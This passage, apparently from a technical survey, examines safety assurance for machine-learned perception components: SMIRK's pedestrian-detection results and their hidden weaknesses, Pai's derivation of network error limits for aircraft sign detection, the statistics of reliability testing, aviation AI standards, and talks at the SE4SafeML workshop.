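Keeping each figure in one set makes the tests harder to pass by memorisation, but it also means that the detector learned from no images of children or construction workers, because the development data contain none. The team's balance check does not reveal this gap because it counts all eight figures together. Children make up 12.5% of the whole collection, which is close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden.

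In stage 4 the team trained the detector and ran the internal test, in which the component missed pedestrians in 0.31% of images within 50 metres. In stage 5 engineers from Infotiv, which had no part in building the model, tested it on the verification data and found a miss rate of 3.2%, ten times higher but still under the limit of 7%. In stage 6 the team put the component into the simulated car and recorded its known weaknesses in the error log.

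### The verification results

These are the main results on the verification data:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

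The detector alone fails the third requirement. Adding the autoencoder lets SMIRK meet it but makes every other figure worse. Within 80 metres, the autoencoder removed 307 false positives and added 2,762 misses, or nine for each false positive removed.

That ratio makes the autoencoder look worse than it is, because 97% of the images contain a pedestrian and hardly any contain another object. The imbalance also makes the detector look better than it is. Subtracting the images of the three figures from the total leaves 1,000 images of cubes and pyramids, on which the detector alone produced 456 false positives, compared with 688 on 1,000 images of spheres and cones in the internal test. A rate of 0.21% per image therefore mostly reflects how few shapes the team put in the test, and it would have nearly doubled with twice as many.

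With the autoencoder, none of the shapes produced a false positive. In the few remaining false positives, the detector found a pedestrian but drew a poor box, so braking would have been right.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the car meets on the road. Suppose it meets n_o harmless objects and n_p pedestrians. Let a and b be the shares of each that only the autoencoder rejects, and let h_g and h_m be the average harm from a ghost braking and from a missed pedestrian. The autoencoder then reduces harm overall if

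n_o · a · h_g > n_p · b · h_m

In the verification data, a is about 0.46, and b is about 0.03 within 50 metres. If the two kinds of harm were equal, the autoencoder would do more good than harm wherever the car met more than about one such object for every 14 pedestrians. A missed pedestrian is much worse when the driver fails to react than when the driver brakes in time, so h_m depends heavily on how attentive drivers are. SMIRK's requirements set a separate limit for each hazard without weighing one against the other, so a team could meet both limits with an autoencoder that does more harm than good.

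### Why the detector mistook pyramids for people

Borg and colleagues trace part of the problem to their synthetic data. To learn to recognise pedestrians, a detector also needs negative examples, which are images or parts of images without pedestrians. Real road footage supplies many of these, such as signs, trees, animals and rubbish bins. In the simulator, objects appear only if someone scripts them, and almost nothing in the background varied except the clouds.

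A detector trained on such data can do well by treating anything that stands out from the road as a person. The team found that their detector could not tell pedestrians from simple shapes until they added images with cylinders to the training data. Even then, it often mistook other shapes for pedestrians, which suggests it had learned little more than to ignore cylinders.

More scripts would help, but the developers would have to think of every object in advance. Burton raised the same difficulty about requirements, noting that whatever is missing from the training data is likely to be missing from the specification too. Borg and colleagues consider it an open question how to specify negative examples for synthetic data. They expect their requirements to carry over to real cars, and the data and deployment stages to change most.

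### The construction worker

The paper also reports results for parts of the verification data, including men, women and children. Since there is only one figure of each kind, these are really results for three individuals:

| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker ("male") | 69,292 | 54 | 2,600 |
| Businesswoman ("female") | 69,291 | 74 | 87 |
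| Child | 69,301 | 4,126 | 4,329 |

SMIRK missed the child mostly beyond 80 metres, where the child fills only a few pixels and the requirements no longer apply. Borg and colleagues examined these misses, called children "the most troublesome slice", and showed that SMIRK stayed within its limits for children. With the autoencoder, SMIRK missed the child in 0.81% of images within 50 metres.

The construction worker is the more serious case. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the autoencoder added, and all of those occurred within 50 metres. If the three pedestrian figures appear equally often at that range, SMIRK missed him in about 8.5% of images, which is above the 7% limit. SMIRK still passed because the limit applies to the average over all three, and it rarely missed the other two. The earlier invented example of the wheelchair users shows the same effect.

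In Assurance 2.0 terms, this is a rebutting defeater for the claim that SMIRK identifies pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. The detector found the worker almost every time, but the autoencoder then rejected him, probably because he does not look like the two men and one woman in the development data, who wear casual or office clothes. If so, the autoencoder worked as designed, since it was built to reject whatever differs from the training images. The flaw is that SMIRK treats anything unlike the training images as not a pedestrian, when some pedestrians also look unlike them.

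The internal test did not reveal this because the autoencoder added only 21 misses on that test's two figures. A different split of the eight figures could have kept the worker out of the verification data, and the published miss rate would then probably have been far below 3.2%. The verification data has 208,884 images but only three pedestrians, so it is much weaker evidence about people in general than the number of images suggests.

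SMIRK's rule about rejected objects adds to the problem, because SMIRK will not brake for the worker at all if the autoencoder rejects him in the first image. Without the rule, a wrong rejection might delay braking by a tenth of a second, since the next image could correct it.

A team could answer this defeater by applying the 7% limit to each figure, training on more varied people, or requiring several rejections before SMIRK gives up on an object. None of these would be difficult in a simulator. AMLAS led the team to publish the results that reveal the problem, but it did not prevent the problem. An unfamiliar kind of person is a different sort of change from the frost and dim light that AMLAS-r deals with, so a team would have to argue separately that its system can handle such a person.

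### A limit of 1% or 3%

As written, one requirement allows at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images to contain two or more images in which SMIRK misses a pedestrian within 80 metres. However, Borg and colleagues apply a limit of 3% when they report the test results. The journal version has the same mismatch, and the paper does not explain it.

The difference between the two limits determines whether SMIRK passes. The detector alone has two or more misses in 0.13% of sequences, which meets both limits. With the autoencoder, the figure is 2.3%, which meets the 3% limit but not the written one. One of the limits may be a mistake, but the claim that SMIRK meets all its requirements lacks support until the safety case makes clear which limit is correct.

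The requirement also fits SMIRK poorly. It tolerates a miss in one of five images because the other four should make up for it. That works when the detector misses a pedestrian, but not when the autoencoder rejects one, because SMIRK then ignores the later images.

### Driving tests

Tests on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time, so the team also ran SMIRK in driving scenarios. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, as well as the car's speed, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. The team used pairwise testing to reduce these to 25 scenarios in which every value of one factor occurs at least once with every value of each other factor. Another 13 scenarios put a shape in the car's path. The team then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% to the numerical values.

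SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and never braked for a shape, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 metres per second before the impact. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which slowed from 16 to 15.99 metres per second before the impact. Both runs count as passes because the requirement is to start braking when a collision is imminent, and some collisions are unavoidable.

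In the second collision, the car and the pedestrian approached each other at about 19 metres per second, so the 20 metres between them gave the car roughly one second to brake. Full braking for one second should have slowed the car by several metres per second, as it did in the other collision, but it slowed by only 0.01. The results table lists a delay of zero, but it measures the delay from when the radar program reports a collision course, so it would not show whether the radar program itself was late. Borg and colleagues mention only the short distance.

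The car's recorded speed also falls outside the planned range in about half of the scenarios. In one, the car should have travelled at 15 to 20 metres per second but was recorded at 3.7. As a result, some pairs of values never occur. In the 25 published runs, the child never faces a car faster than 14 metres per second (50 km/h), although the ODD allows 70 km/h.

These tests also don't rule out the problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of the 25 scenarios and in their four random variants, and SMIRK braked all eight times. If the autoencoder rejected him in 8.5% of encounters, eight successes in a row would still happen about half the time.

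The radar is also simplified. The team gave every pedestrian the same radar signature and every shape a spherical one. People can easily see how realistic a simulated image is, but judging a simulated radar echo takes a sensor expert. The team acknowledges that better signatures might have changed the results.

Infotiv's engineers led the verification work, but the paper's first three authors decided that SMIRK had passed the two tests of its main requirements. They work at RISE and Semcon, the organisations that developed the model. This does little harm in an open research project, since anyone can check the results, but a regulator would want someone else to make that decision.

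### How the team counted errors and chose a model

A reader might expect "false positive" to mean that the detector saw a pedestrian where there was none. In object detection it has a wider meaning, and Borg and colleagues spent a lot of time agreeing on it within the project. They compared each predicted box with the true one by a standard measure, intersection over union:

IoU = (area that both boxes cover) / (area that at least one of them covers)

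A detection is a true positive if its IoU is at least 0.5 and a false positive otherwise, even if there is a pedestrian in the box. A false negative, or miss, is a pedestrian for whom the detector drew no box at all.

When a pedestrian appears small in the image, an error of a few pixels can turn a detection into a false positive. If a distant child fills 4 by 10 pixels, a box of the right size that is one pixel too far right and one too low has an IoU of 27/53, or 0.51. Shifting the box one more pixel to the right lowers the IoU to 0.29, which makes it a false positive, but the car should brake in both cases. For this reason, the team used "false positive" only for the detector and "ghost braking" for the car, and recommends training staff in what the terms mean.

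The SMIRK team reported false positives per image instead of a false positive rate, because an image contains endless places where the detector correctly drew no box, and there is no sensible way to count them as true negatives. For the miss rate, the team divided by all images within 50 metres, including those in which nobody was visible. Dividing only by the 87,012 images in which the detector should have found someone raises the miss rate from 3.2% to 3.4%. The difference doesn't matter here, but it would if most of the images showed empty road, as they would on a real drive.

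The choice of a model involves a similar decision. Training produces many versions of a network, and a formula called a fitness function picks the one to keep. YOLOv5's default formula is

fitness = 0.1 · AP(0.5) + 0.9 · mean AP(0.5 to 0.95)

AP, or average precision, summarises how well the detector finds pedestrians without raising false alarms. The number in brackets is the IoU at which a box counts as correct. The default formula gives most of the weight to an average over ten IoU values, so it favours models that draw tight boxes. Borg and colleagues used AP(0.5) alone because they wanted a measure that was easy to interpret, and the decision to brake does not require a tight box.

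They point out that a fitness function could also reward fairness, for instance by counting results for women and children separately. This would make the trade-offs explicit, and everyone on the project would have to agree on the weights. It would not have prevented the failure involving the construction worker, though, because the function is applied to the detector and the autoencoder was at fault. To choose the safest combination, a team has to score the two networks together.

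### Partners who did not want to be named

Borg and colleagues report that the partner companies worried about liability and were highly reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest responsibility for SMIRK's safety. They also report that legal discussions can stop such a project completely. The partners went ahead after the team removed most of the information about who contributed what and added disclaimers that put all risk on the user. The team accepts that this compromise threatens the validity of the work.

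Publishing SMIRK's safety case presumably carried little legal risk, because the braking system exists only in a simulator. A carmaker that published the safety case for a real one would be giving injured people and their lawyers a list of the doubts it had known about. The openness that Bloomfield and Rushby want is therefore harder to achieve in industry, where honestly recording a defeater can create evidence against the company. This legal risk is also a reason to be careful about treating SMIRK as typical, since companies may well write franker or less careful cases in private, and outsiders cannot tell which.

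Keeping the evidence available was also difficult. The images take up 185 gigabytes, far more than the code's hosting site recommends, and none of the partners volunteered to store them long term. AI Sweden, a non-profit organisation, agreed to host them after lengthy negotiations. Research funding usually ends with the project, but someone would have to maintain the safety case for a real car as long as the car is on the road, and update it whenever the detector changed.

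## From an aircraft's safety target to a network's error limit

Aircraft engineers decide how often a dangerous failure may happen, and then divide that allowance among the parts of the system. The SMIRK team, by contrast, did not derive its 7% limit for missed pedestrians from a tolerable number of collisions. Aircraft engineers have long used their method for hardware, and Pai (2025) tries it on a neural network in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*.

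The network is part of an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. It checks images from a forward-facing camera for No Entry signs. When it detects one, the system warns the crew that they are close to a restricted area, such as a taxiway for traffic in the other direction. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai's analysis covers only the warning.

### Failure probabilities for software

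Aircraft engineers set two kinds of target, both of which become stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. A quantitative safety objective is an upper limit on the average probability of a harmful event. A development assurance level is aviation's counterpart of an ASIL. Hardware can have both, but conventional software has only an assurance level, because its failures are systematic and developers are supposed to find and correct their causes.

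A trained network's errors are systematic too, since it always gives the same answer for the same image. Pai gives it a failure probability anyway, because the images it receives vary. Let 1_f(x) be 1 if the network f gives the wrong answer for image x, and 0 if it gives the right one. Then, summing over all possible images,

Pr(failure) = Σ 1_f(x) · Pr(x)

A network's error rate is the share of images it gets wrong in service, so it depends on the mix of airports, weather and light. The same definition would work for a conventional program, but programmers normally correct the errors they know about.

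### From a missing alert to a missed image

The derivation takes five steps:

1. A missing alert counts as a minor failure, because the pilots are still looking out and remain the main safeguard. Regulatory guidance allows a minor failure at most once in 1,000 flight hours.
2. A fault tree, which is a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes, divides this allowance among the components. Failures caused by the network's misses get 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An average flight includes two No Entry signs, so each encounter gets 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.
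3. The system must be able to detect a sign from 85 metres. At the top taxiing speed of 15.4 metres per second, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about 66 metres to stop. This leaves a little over a second to find the sign, and in that time the system works with 12 images.
4. In each image the network either detects the sign (a hit) or does not (a miss). A programmed rule confirms the sign if there are at least 6 hits, in any order. The alert is therefore missing if there are 7 or more misses.
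5. If the network misses the sign in each image with the same probability p, and the misses are independent, then

Pr(no alert) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The formula gives the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit for p at 0.1, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. So a system that may miss only 1 sign in 5,000 can use a network that misses the sign in 1 image out of 10.

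The formula is sensitive to its settings. Pai took the braking system from a 2024 safety assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues, who required five hits and let the network miss 19% of images. With those settings the formula gives about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

On a test set, the limit becomes a familiar metric, a recall of at least 90%, which means that the network finds the sign in at least 90% of the images that contain one. To decide how many images the test needs, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a measured average can stray from the true one:

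n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

The tolerance ε is 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ, the accepted chance of exceeding it, is 1 in 1,000. With these values, the inequality requires 26,393 independent images. Pai calls this number pessimistic because the inequality holds for any distribution of the data and other methods may need fewer.

Another of Pai's ten requirements is much stricter than the rest if read literally. It limits the share of misses in each set of 12 images to 0.187, which allows at most two misses. A network that misses 10% of images at random would exceed this limit in about 11% of sets, even though the alert still works with six misses.

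### False alarms and correlated images

Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign and analyses only encounters with a sign, so false alarms do not affect the calculation. If the rule required only one detection in 12 images, a network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target, but a single false detection would trigger an alert. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic without a limit on false detections, and plans to add one.

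The assumption that misses are independent is a bigger problem, because glare or a dirty lens that hides a sign in one video frame will probably hide it in the next, just as the coat hides a pedestrian in several images in a row.

Suppose glare affects 1 approach in 100, and the network misses the sign in 90% of images taken in glare and 9% of other images. Its average miss rate is 9.8%, within the limit. But nearly every approach in glare ends without an alert, so the system fails about once in 100 encounters, 50 times as often as the target allows.

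Correlation also reduces what a test set is worth. If any two images from the same approach have correlation r, then m images from that approach carry about as much information about the average miss rate as

m / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent ones. With 12 images and a correlation of 0.5, that is fewer than two. A test set of 26,393 images taken 12 at a time would be worth about 4,000.

Pai accepts that the images are not independent but replies that the formula is only for setting requirements. Engineers must then verify the component on real image sequences, against the original limit of 1 missed sign in 5,000 as well as the limits derived from it. The formula is therefore a reasonable way to choose a first target for the network's developers, but it does not support Pai's stronger claim that the derived requirements meet the safety objective "by construction". In the glare example, a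 network meets the 10% limit and the system still fails far too often, so the evidence that the system meets the objective has to come from counting missed signs.

### How much testing a target needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a perfect record would have only a 5% chance:

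(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last line holds because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Showing that the alert fails in at most 1 encounter in 5,000 therefore takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure. A team could collect these encounters with a camera on a car, but it would have to visit many airports, because a thousand approaches to the same sign are not a thousand independent trials.

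For failures that could destroy an airliner, the usual target is one per billion flight hours. Showing that an aircraft meets this target takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Two papers from 1993 made this argument about software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods would require exorbitant amounts of testing. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted their 1993 paper. Standards do not fully reflect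 these conclusions. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its top integrity level, but also includes a warning that it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability this way.

SMIRK braked correctly in all 25 pedestrian scenarios. Even if the scenarios had been sampled at random from real driving, this result would show only that its failure rate is below about 11%.

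The 1993 papers were about programmed software, whose developers could also rely on other evidence, such as reviews that trace each line of code to a requirement. Much of that evidence is missing for a learned component, so its safety argument has to depend more on statistics. Researchers have proposed several ways to make the statistical argument with less testing.

### Redundant sensors

The most direct way is to use several sensors and act on what most of them detect. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*. They warn of an "approval trap", in which a company builds a car and then finds that demonstrating its safety by road testing would take a large fleet many years.

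In their simplified example, a car brakes if at least two of three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and if the misses are independent, the car fails to brake with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so the design reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

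The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this "in this first analysis" because the sensors are a camera, a lidar and a radar. This reason is better than most, since darkness affects a camera but not a radar. But if spray from a lorry blinds the camera and the lidar together in 1 encounter out of 1,000, the car fails about 90 times as often as calculated, and a test with 1,000 encounters has a 37% chance of containing no such case. Showing by testing alone that joint failures happen less than once in 100,000 encounters would take 300,000 encounters without one, which is more than the design was supposed to save. The full BMW framework includes a separate analysis of dependent performance, and the case for redundancy depends mostly on that analysis.

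Butler and Finelli had raised the same objection to software written in several versions by separate teams. Experiments cannot justify the assumption that the versions fail independently at very high reliability. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of the paper, they also found the subjective arguments for this assumption too weak. Even so, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, see clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, although researchers disagree on by how much.

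Redundancy can also introduce failures. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler discuss an F-16 with three flight-control channels. Most of its in-flight anomalies came from design oversights that emerged when engineers integrated the channels.

### Designing around a weak component

Another approach is to put the network where its failures do little harm. The aircraft warning already does this, and its target is a modest 10⁻³ per flight hour only because the pilots are the main safeguard. According to *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), a sign detector similar to the one it describes can have level D, near the bottom of the scale, if the pilot keeps full control, but needs level B or A if it helps to steer an aircraft autonomously.

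If pilots overlooked 1 sign in 1,000 and the system missed 1 in 5,000, both would fail together once in 5 million encounters, provided their failures were independent. But fog makes a sign hard to see for both pilots and cameras, and pilots who rely on the warning may look out less. The minor rating therefore depends partly on how pilots will behave once they have the system, which tests of the network cannot measure.

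Littlewood and Rushby studied a more formal arrangement with two channels, either of which can keep the system safe. Channel A is complex and certain to have some faults. Channel B is so simple that it may have none. According to *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, this leads to a formula that any engineer can work out. In its simplest form,

Pr(both fail) ≤ Pr(A fails) · Pr(B is not perfect)

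B never fails if it is perfect. Otherwise, the formula uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. There is no need to show that the two channels fail independently, because whether B has a fault is fixed before any encounter begins.

For the taxiing aircraft, B could be a program that compares the aircraft's position with a map of restricted areas. If the network misses 1 sign in 5,000 and an assessor is 99% sure that B is perfect, the bound is 1 in 500,000. But the map and the position signal would have to be perfect as well as the code, and airports sometimes change their taxiways. The 99% is also a judgement that no practical amount of testing could confirm. The approach suits tasks in which a simple check can prevent the harm, but it offers little for a pedestrian detector because nobody has a simple program that recognises pedestrians.

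### Evidence from before the test

The 3/n bound does not use anything an assessor knew before testing. Bayesian methods include that knowledge in a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update the prior with the test results. Werling and colleagues use a prior in which every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, and estimate the miss probability of a sensor with no recorded misses at 1/1002 instead of zero.

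With that prior, the probability that the next m trials all succeed after n successes is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

If each hour counts as a trial and the prior is neutral, a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 10,000 without failure, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a billion more. A neutral prior therefore does little to solve the problem.

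A stronger prior could close the gap, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on that prior. Suppose an earlier version of a network ran for a million hours in service without failure. Those hours count in the new version's favour if it is at least as good. But retraining changed the network's weights, and the assessor has little evidence for deciding how far to discount the old record. Littlewood judged in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". Prior evidence is most useful for modest targets, where a team can still collect enough new data to correct an overly optimistic prior.

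### Separate estimates for fog and daylight

In the glare example, an average over all approaches hid a dangerous group. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) avoids this by dividing the operational design domain into situations, such as a rainy night, and keeping a separate estimate for each. If the system assigns an 80% probability to being in one situation, a failure adds 0.8 to that situation's count and a total of 0.2 to the others. The method then weights each estimate by how often its situation occurs to get an overall figure.

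In a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates, the estimates approached the true values over 5,000 cycles. Herd and colleagues then tested a current object detector, YOLOv12, on 10,000 labelled road images. Some of its results for people were:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 |
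| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 |

A safety case that gave only the overall recall of 65% would hide the result for fog. But that result is based on just 22 people, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 8% to 45%. Even that interval assumes that the 22 outcomes are independent, and several of these people may have been standing together in one image. Herd and colleagues say that failures may cluster within a situation, such as among people in dark clothes at night.

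The choice of prior matters most where data are scarce. Changing it from pessimistic to optimistic moved the estimate for fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but barely changed the estimate for clear days. The effect is small even in fog because Herd and colleagues give the prior the weight of only two observations. The data for foggy nights contained only one truck, which the detector missed, so the estimated recall of 0.333 for trucks in those conditions comes almost entirely from the prior.

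For the aircraft, a team could require the network to miss at most 10% of images in every situation. The network's performance in glare would then fail the requirement, provided the team had listed glare as a situation. Pai's formula would also be more accurate within each situation, since the images would no longer share a hidden cause such as glare.

But estimating each situation separately requires more testing. Showing that the alert fails at most once in 5,000 encounters in each of 100 situations takes 1.5 million encounters. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, and Herd and colleagues expect a realistic domain to have dozens of conditions. They suggest reducing the number by grouping situations in a hierarchy. So far, the method is better at showing where evidence is missing than at reducing how much evidence a team needs.

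### Aviation rules in October 2026

Aircraft software normally follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard. Like the other guidelines in force, it deliberately avoids failure probabilities and relies on a disciplined process. That process assumes that people write the requirements and the design, and that a reviewer can trace source code back to what the system is for. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes a mismatch with machine learning, because nobody can trace a network's detailed design to a function. Researchers had found much the same mismatch in ISO 26262.

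Europe's aviation regulator, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that cooperates with them under their oversight (Level 2), and advanced automation with little or no human intervention (Level 3). Its guidance so far, listed in a conference paper by EASA (2026), includes a March 2024 concept paper on Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 the agency proposed a new issue of the concept paper, which an announcement by EASA (2026) describes as adding Level 3 and reinforcement learning. Comments closed on 12 August.

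Binding rules are further off. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March but EASA's responses were still pending. A planned second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's conference paper says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, so an applicant who relies on pilots as the main safeguard would have to show that pilots can fill that role.

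SAE International and EUROCAE are writing the standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that would fill the gap left by DO-178C. Their joint committee began in 2019. The first ballot on a draft ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

The draft treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, but it measures correctness by performance against a threshold. Somebody therefore has to justify the threshold, which is the purpose of Pai's method. Parts of Pai's work have informed the committee. The first issue will cover only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It will also exclude any component that needs a level above C.

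The committee says it set the cap because the technology is new, but the cap also keeps the safety targets for learned components roughly within what testing can demonstrate. Level C normally corresponds to a target of one failure per 100,000 flight hours on large aircraft. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this takes 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft flying day and night could complete in about four months. The one-in-a-billion target corresponds to level A. The new standard would not cover the autonomous version of the sign detector, which would be at level B or A.

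## The SE4SafeML workshop of December 2023

The methods in the earlier sections come from research communities that seldom meet. Safety engineers at York developed AMLAS, researchers in automated proof at Stanford developed Reluplex, and software engineers in Toronto measured how much frost people can see through. Some of these people met in San Francisco on 4 December 2023 at the one-day International Workshop on Dependability and Trustworthiness of Safety-Critical Systems with Machine Learned Components (SE4SafeML), held alongside FSE, a leading software engineering conference.

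Marsha Chechik, Boyue Caroline Hu and Lina Marsso, who had worked on requirements taken from human performance, organised the workshop with Sebastian Elbaum and Meriel von Stein. Elbaum and von Stein, at the University of Virginia, had searched for faults in a driver-assistance network. The organisers invited specialists in requirements, modelling, safety, testing, formal verification and machine learning.

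They wanted participants to identify which problems software engineers should own, plan solutions, and sketch a research agenda. Ownership matters in practice because a single failure often has several possible remedies. For example, a data scientist, a programmer and a safety engineer could each have dealt with SMIRK's failure to brake for the construction worker. If nobody owns the problem, each may expect another to solve it.

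An early call for papers gave the date as 20 May 2023. That date falls within the workshop dates in the *Call For Workshop Proposals* for ICSE, another large conference, so the organisers may first have planned to meet there.

### The programme and the proceedings

*Workshops*, the ESEC/FSE guide for organisers, describes a workshop as an "incubator" for a community that shares a research agenda, rather than another place to present full papers. The *Tentative Program* fits this description. It sets aside two hours for group analysis, one at the start of the day and one at the end. The ten talks also had two hours in total, or about 12 minutes each.

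dblp's *SE4SafeML@SIGSOFT FSE 2023*, an entry in a computer science bibliography, lists six papers in the proceedings, 25 pages in all:

| Group | Subject of the talk | Paper in the proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Rule-based testing of neural networks | Yes |
| Safety | Falsification on OpenPilot | No |
| Safety | Systems with feedback loops | Yes |
| Safety | Certifying deep learning at scale | No |
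| Security and privacy | Defence against backdoors in federated learning | Yes |
| Security and privacy | MLGuard, a defence for learned models | Yes |
| Security and privacy | Repairing classifiers while they run | Yes |
| Robustness and performance | Divide-and-conquer testing | No |
| Robustness and performance | Reliability of machine vision | No |
| Robustness and performance | Scalable quantitative analysis | Yes |

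Organisers gave three of the four talks that have no paper. ICSE forbids organisers to submit refereed papers to their own workshops, and the SE4SafeML organisers may have followed a similar rule. Without papers from these four talks, the proceedings omit the organisers' research on vision and driving, and half of the papers come from the security and privacy group, which gave three of the ten talks.

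Two keynotes took another hour and a half. In *When AR met AI*, Barrett (2023) surveyed uses of automated reasoning, the family of techniques behind Reluplex, for robustness, explanations and AI-generated code. Such code differs from the other two subjects because it is a programmed component, even though a learned model wrote it.

Cheng, in *Be careful what you wish for...When should we trust AI?*, described three sources of uncertainty. The first is the physical environment, where dirt on the camera or the road can hide lane markings. The second is the computing environment, including slow networks and attacks. The third is the components themselves, which can interact in unexpected ways after a system reconfigures itself. Cheng wanted engineers to develop, verify and maintain systems with learned components as rigorously as other software, and to design architectures that keep the whole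 system's behaviour acceptable when conditions are uncertain.

### Testing a network with rules about its neurons

An engineer cannot read a detector's weights, but can record which of its neurons are on while it processes an image. Muhammad Usman, Youcheng Sun, Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu spoke about testing networks with rules. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool that infers rules from neuron activations. In the simplest form, a rule is

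these neurons are on and those are off → the network's answer is L

The condition can refer to the neurons' values instead of whether they are on. The tool can keep only the rules with the highest recall, meaning those that cover the largest share of the relevant training examples. It validates rules statistically, and the user can then choose a label whose rules the tool tries to prove.

The two-unit network from the section on ACAS Xu shows how a proof could work. Unit P computes x and unit Q computes −x. If the network returns "right" when P has the larger output and "left" when Q does, the rule "P on, Q off → right" holds for every input, because that pattern occurs only when x is positive. In a larger network, a rule fixes the state of some neurons in advance, so a verifier has fewer cases to check.

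Testers can use such rules to see what a test set has left out. Suppose 70% of the pedestrians in the training images produce one pattern of activations. A test set containing only pedestrians who produce that pattern could be very large and still provide little information about the other 30%. Checking which patterns a test set covers is more informative than checking that every neuron has been active at least once, which Spanfelner and colleagues had dismissed as being of little help.

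Rules inferred from a network describe its actual behavior, but a safety argument also requires a specification of its intended behavior. SMIRK's detector often misclassified simple shapes as people. A rule inferred from it might cover pyramids as well as pedestrians, and proving that rule would show only that the detector makes this error consistently.

### Falsification on OpenPilot

OpenPilot is an open-source system that steers within a lane and controls speed in over 150 car models, with a driver supervising. It relies on supercombo, an end-to-end network of the kind Salay and colleagues advised against. Supercombo predicts lane lines and the positions of cars ahead as well as a path to follow, so engineers can still write properties for some of its intermediate predictions.

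Von Stein and Elbaum (2022), in *Finding Property Violations through Network Falsification*, searched for inputs that violate such properties. Falsification is a directed form of testing. If it finds a counterexample, the property is false, but if it finds none, the property may be true or the search may have been too short.

Their three properties compare an original image x with every altered image x′ within a distance of 10:

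- The network's confidence in the lane lines must not change by more than 10%.
- The far end of the nearest lane lines must not move by more than a quarter of a lane width, or 0.925 metres.
- The confidence in the positions of cars ahead must not change by more than 10%.

They used a standard attack called projected gradient descent (PGD), which works like this:

1. It starts from a random altered image within the allowed distance.
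2. It calculates how to change each pixel to bring the output closer to breaking the property.
3. It makes a small change in that direction, and pulls the image back if it has moved too far from the original.
4. It repeats this for up to 100 steps, then restarts from another random image, up to 100 times. It stops as soon as it finds a counterexample.

They ran the search ten times on each of ten images:

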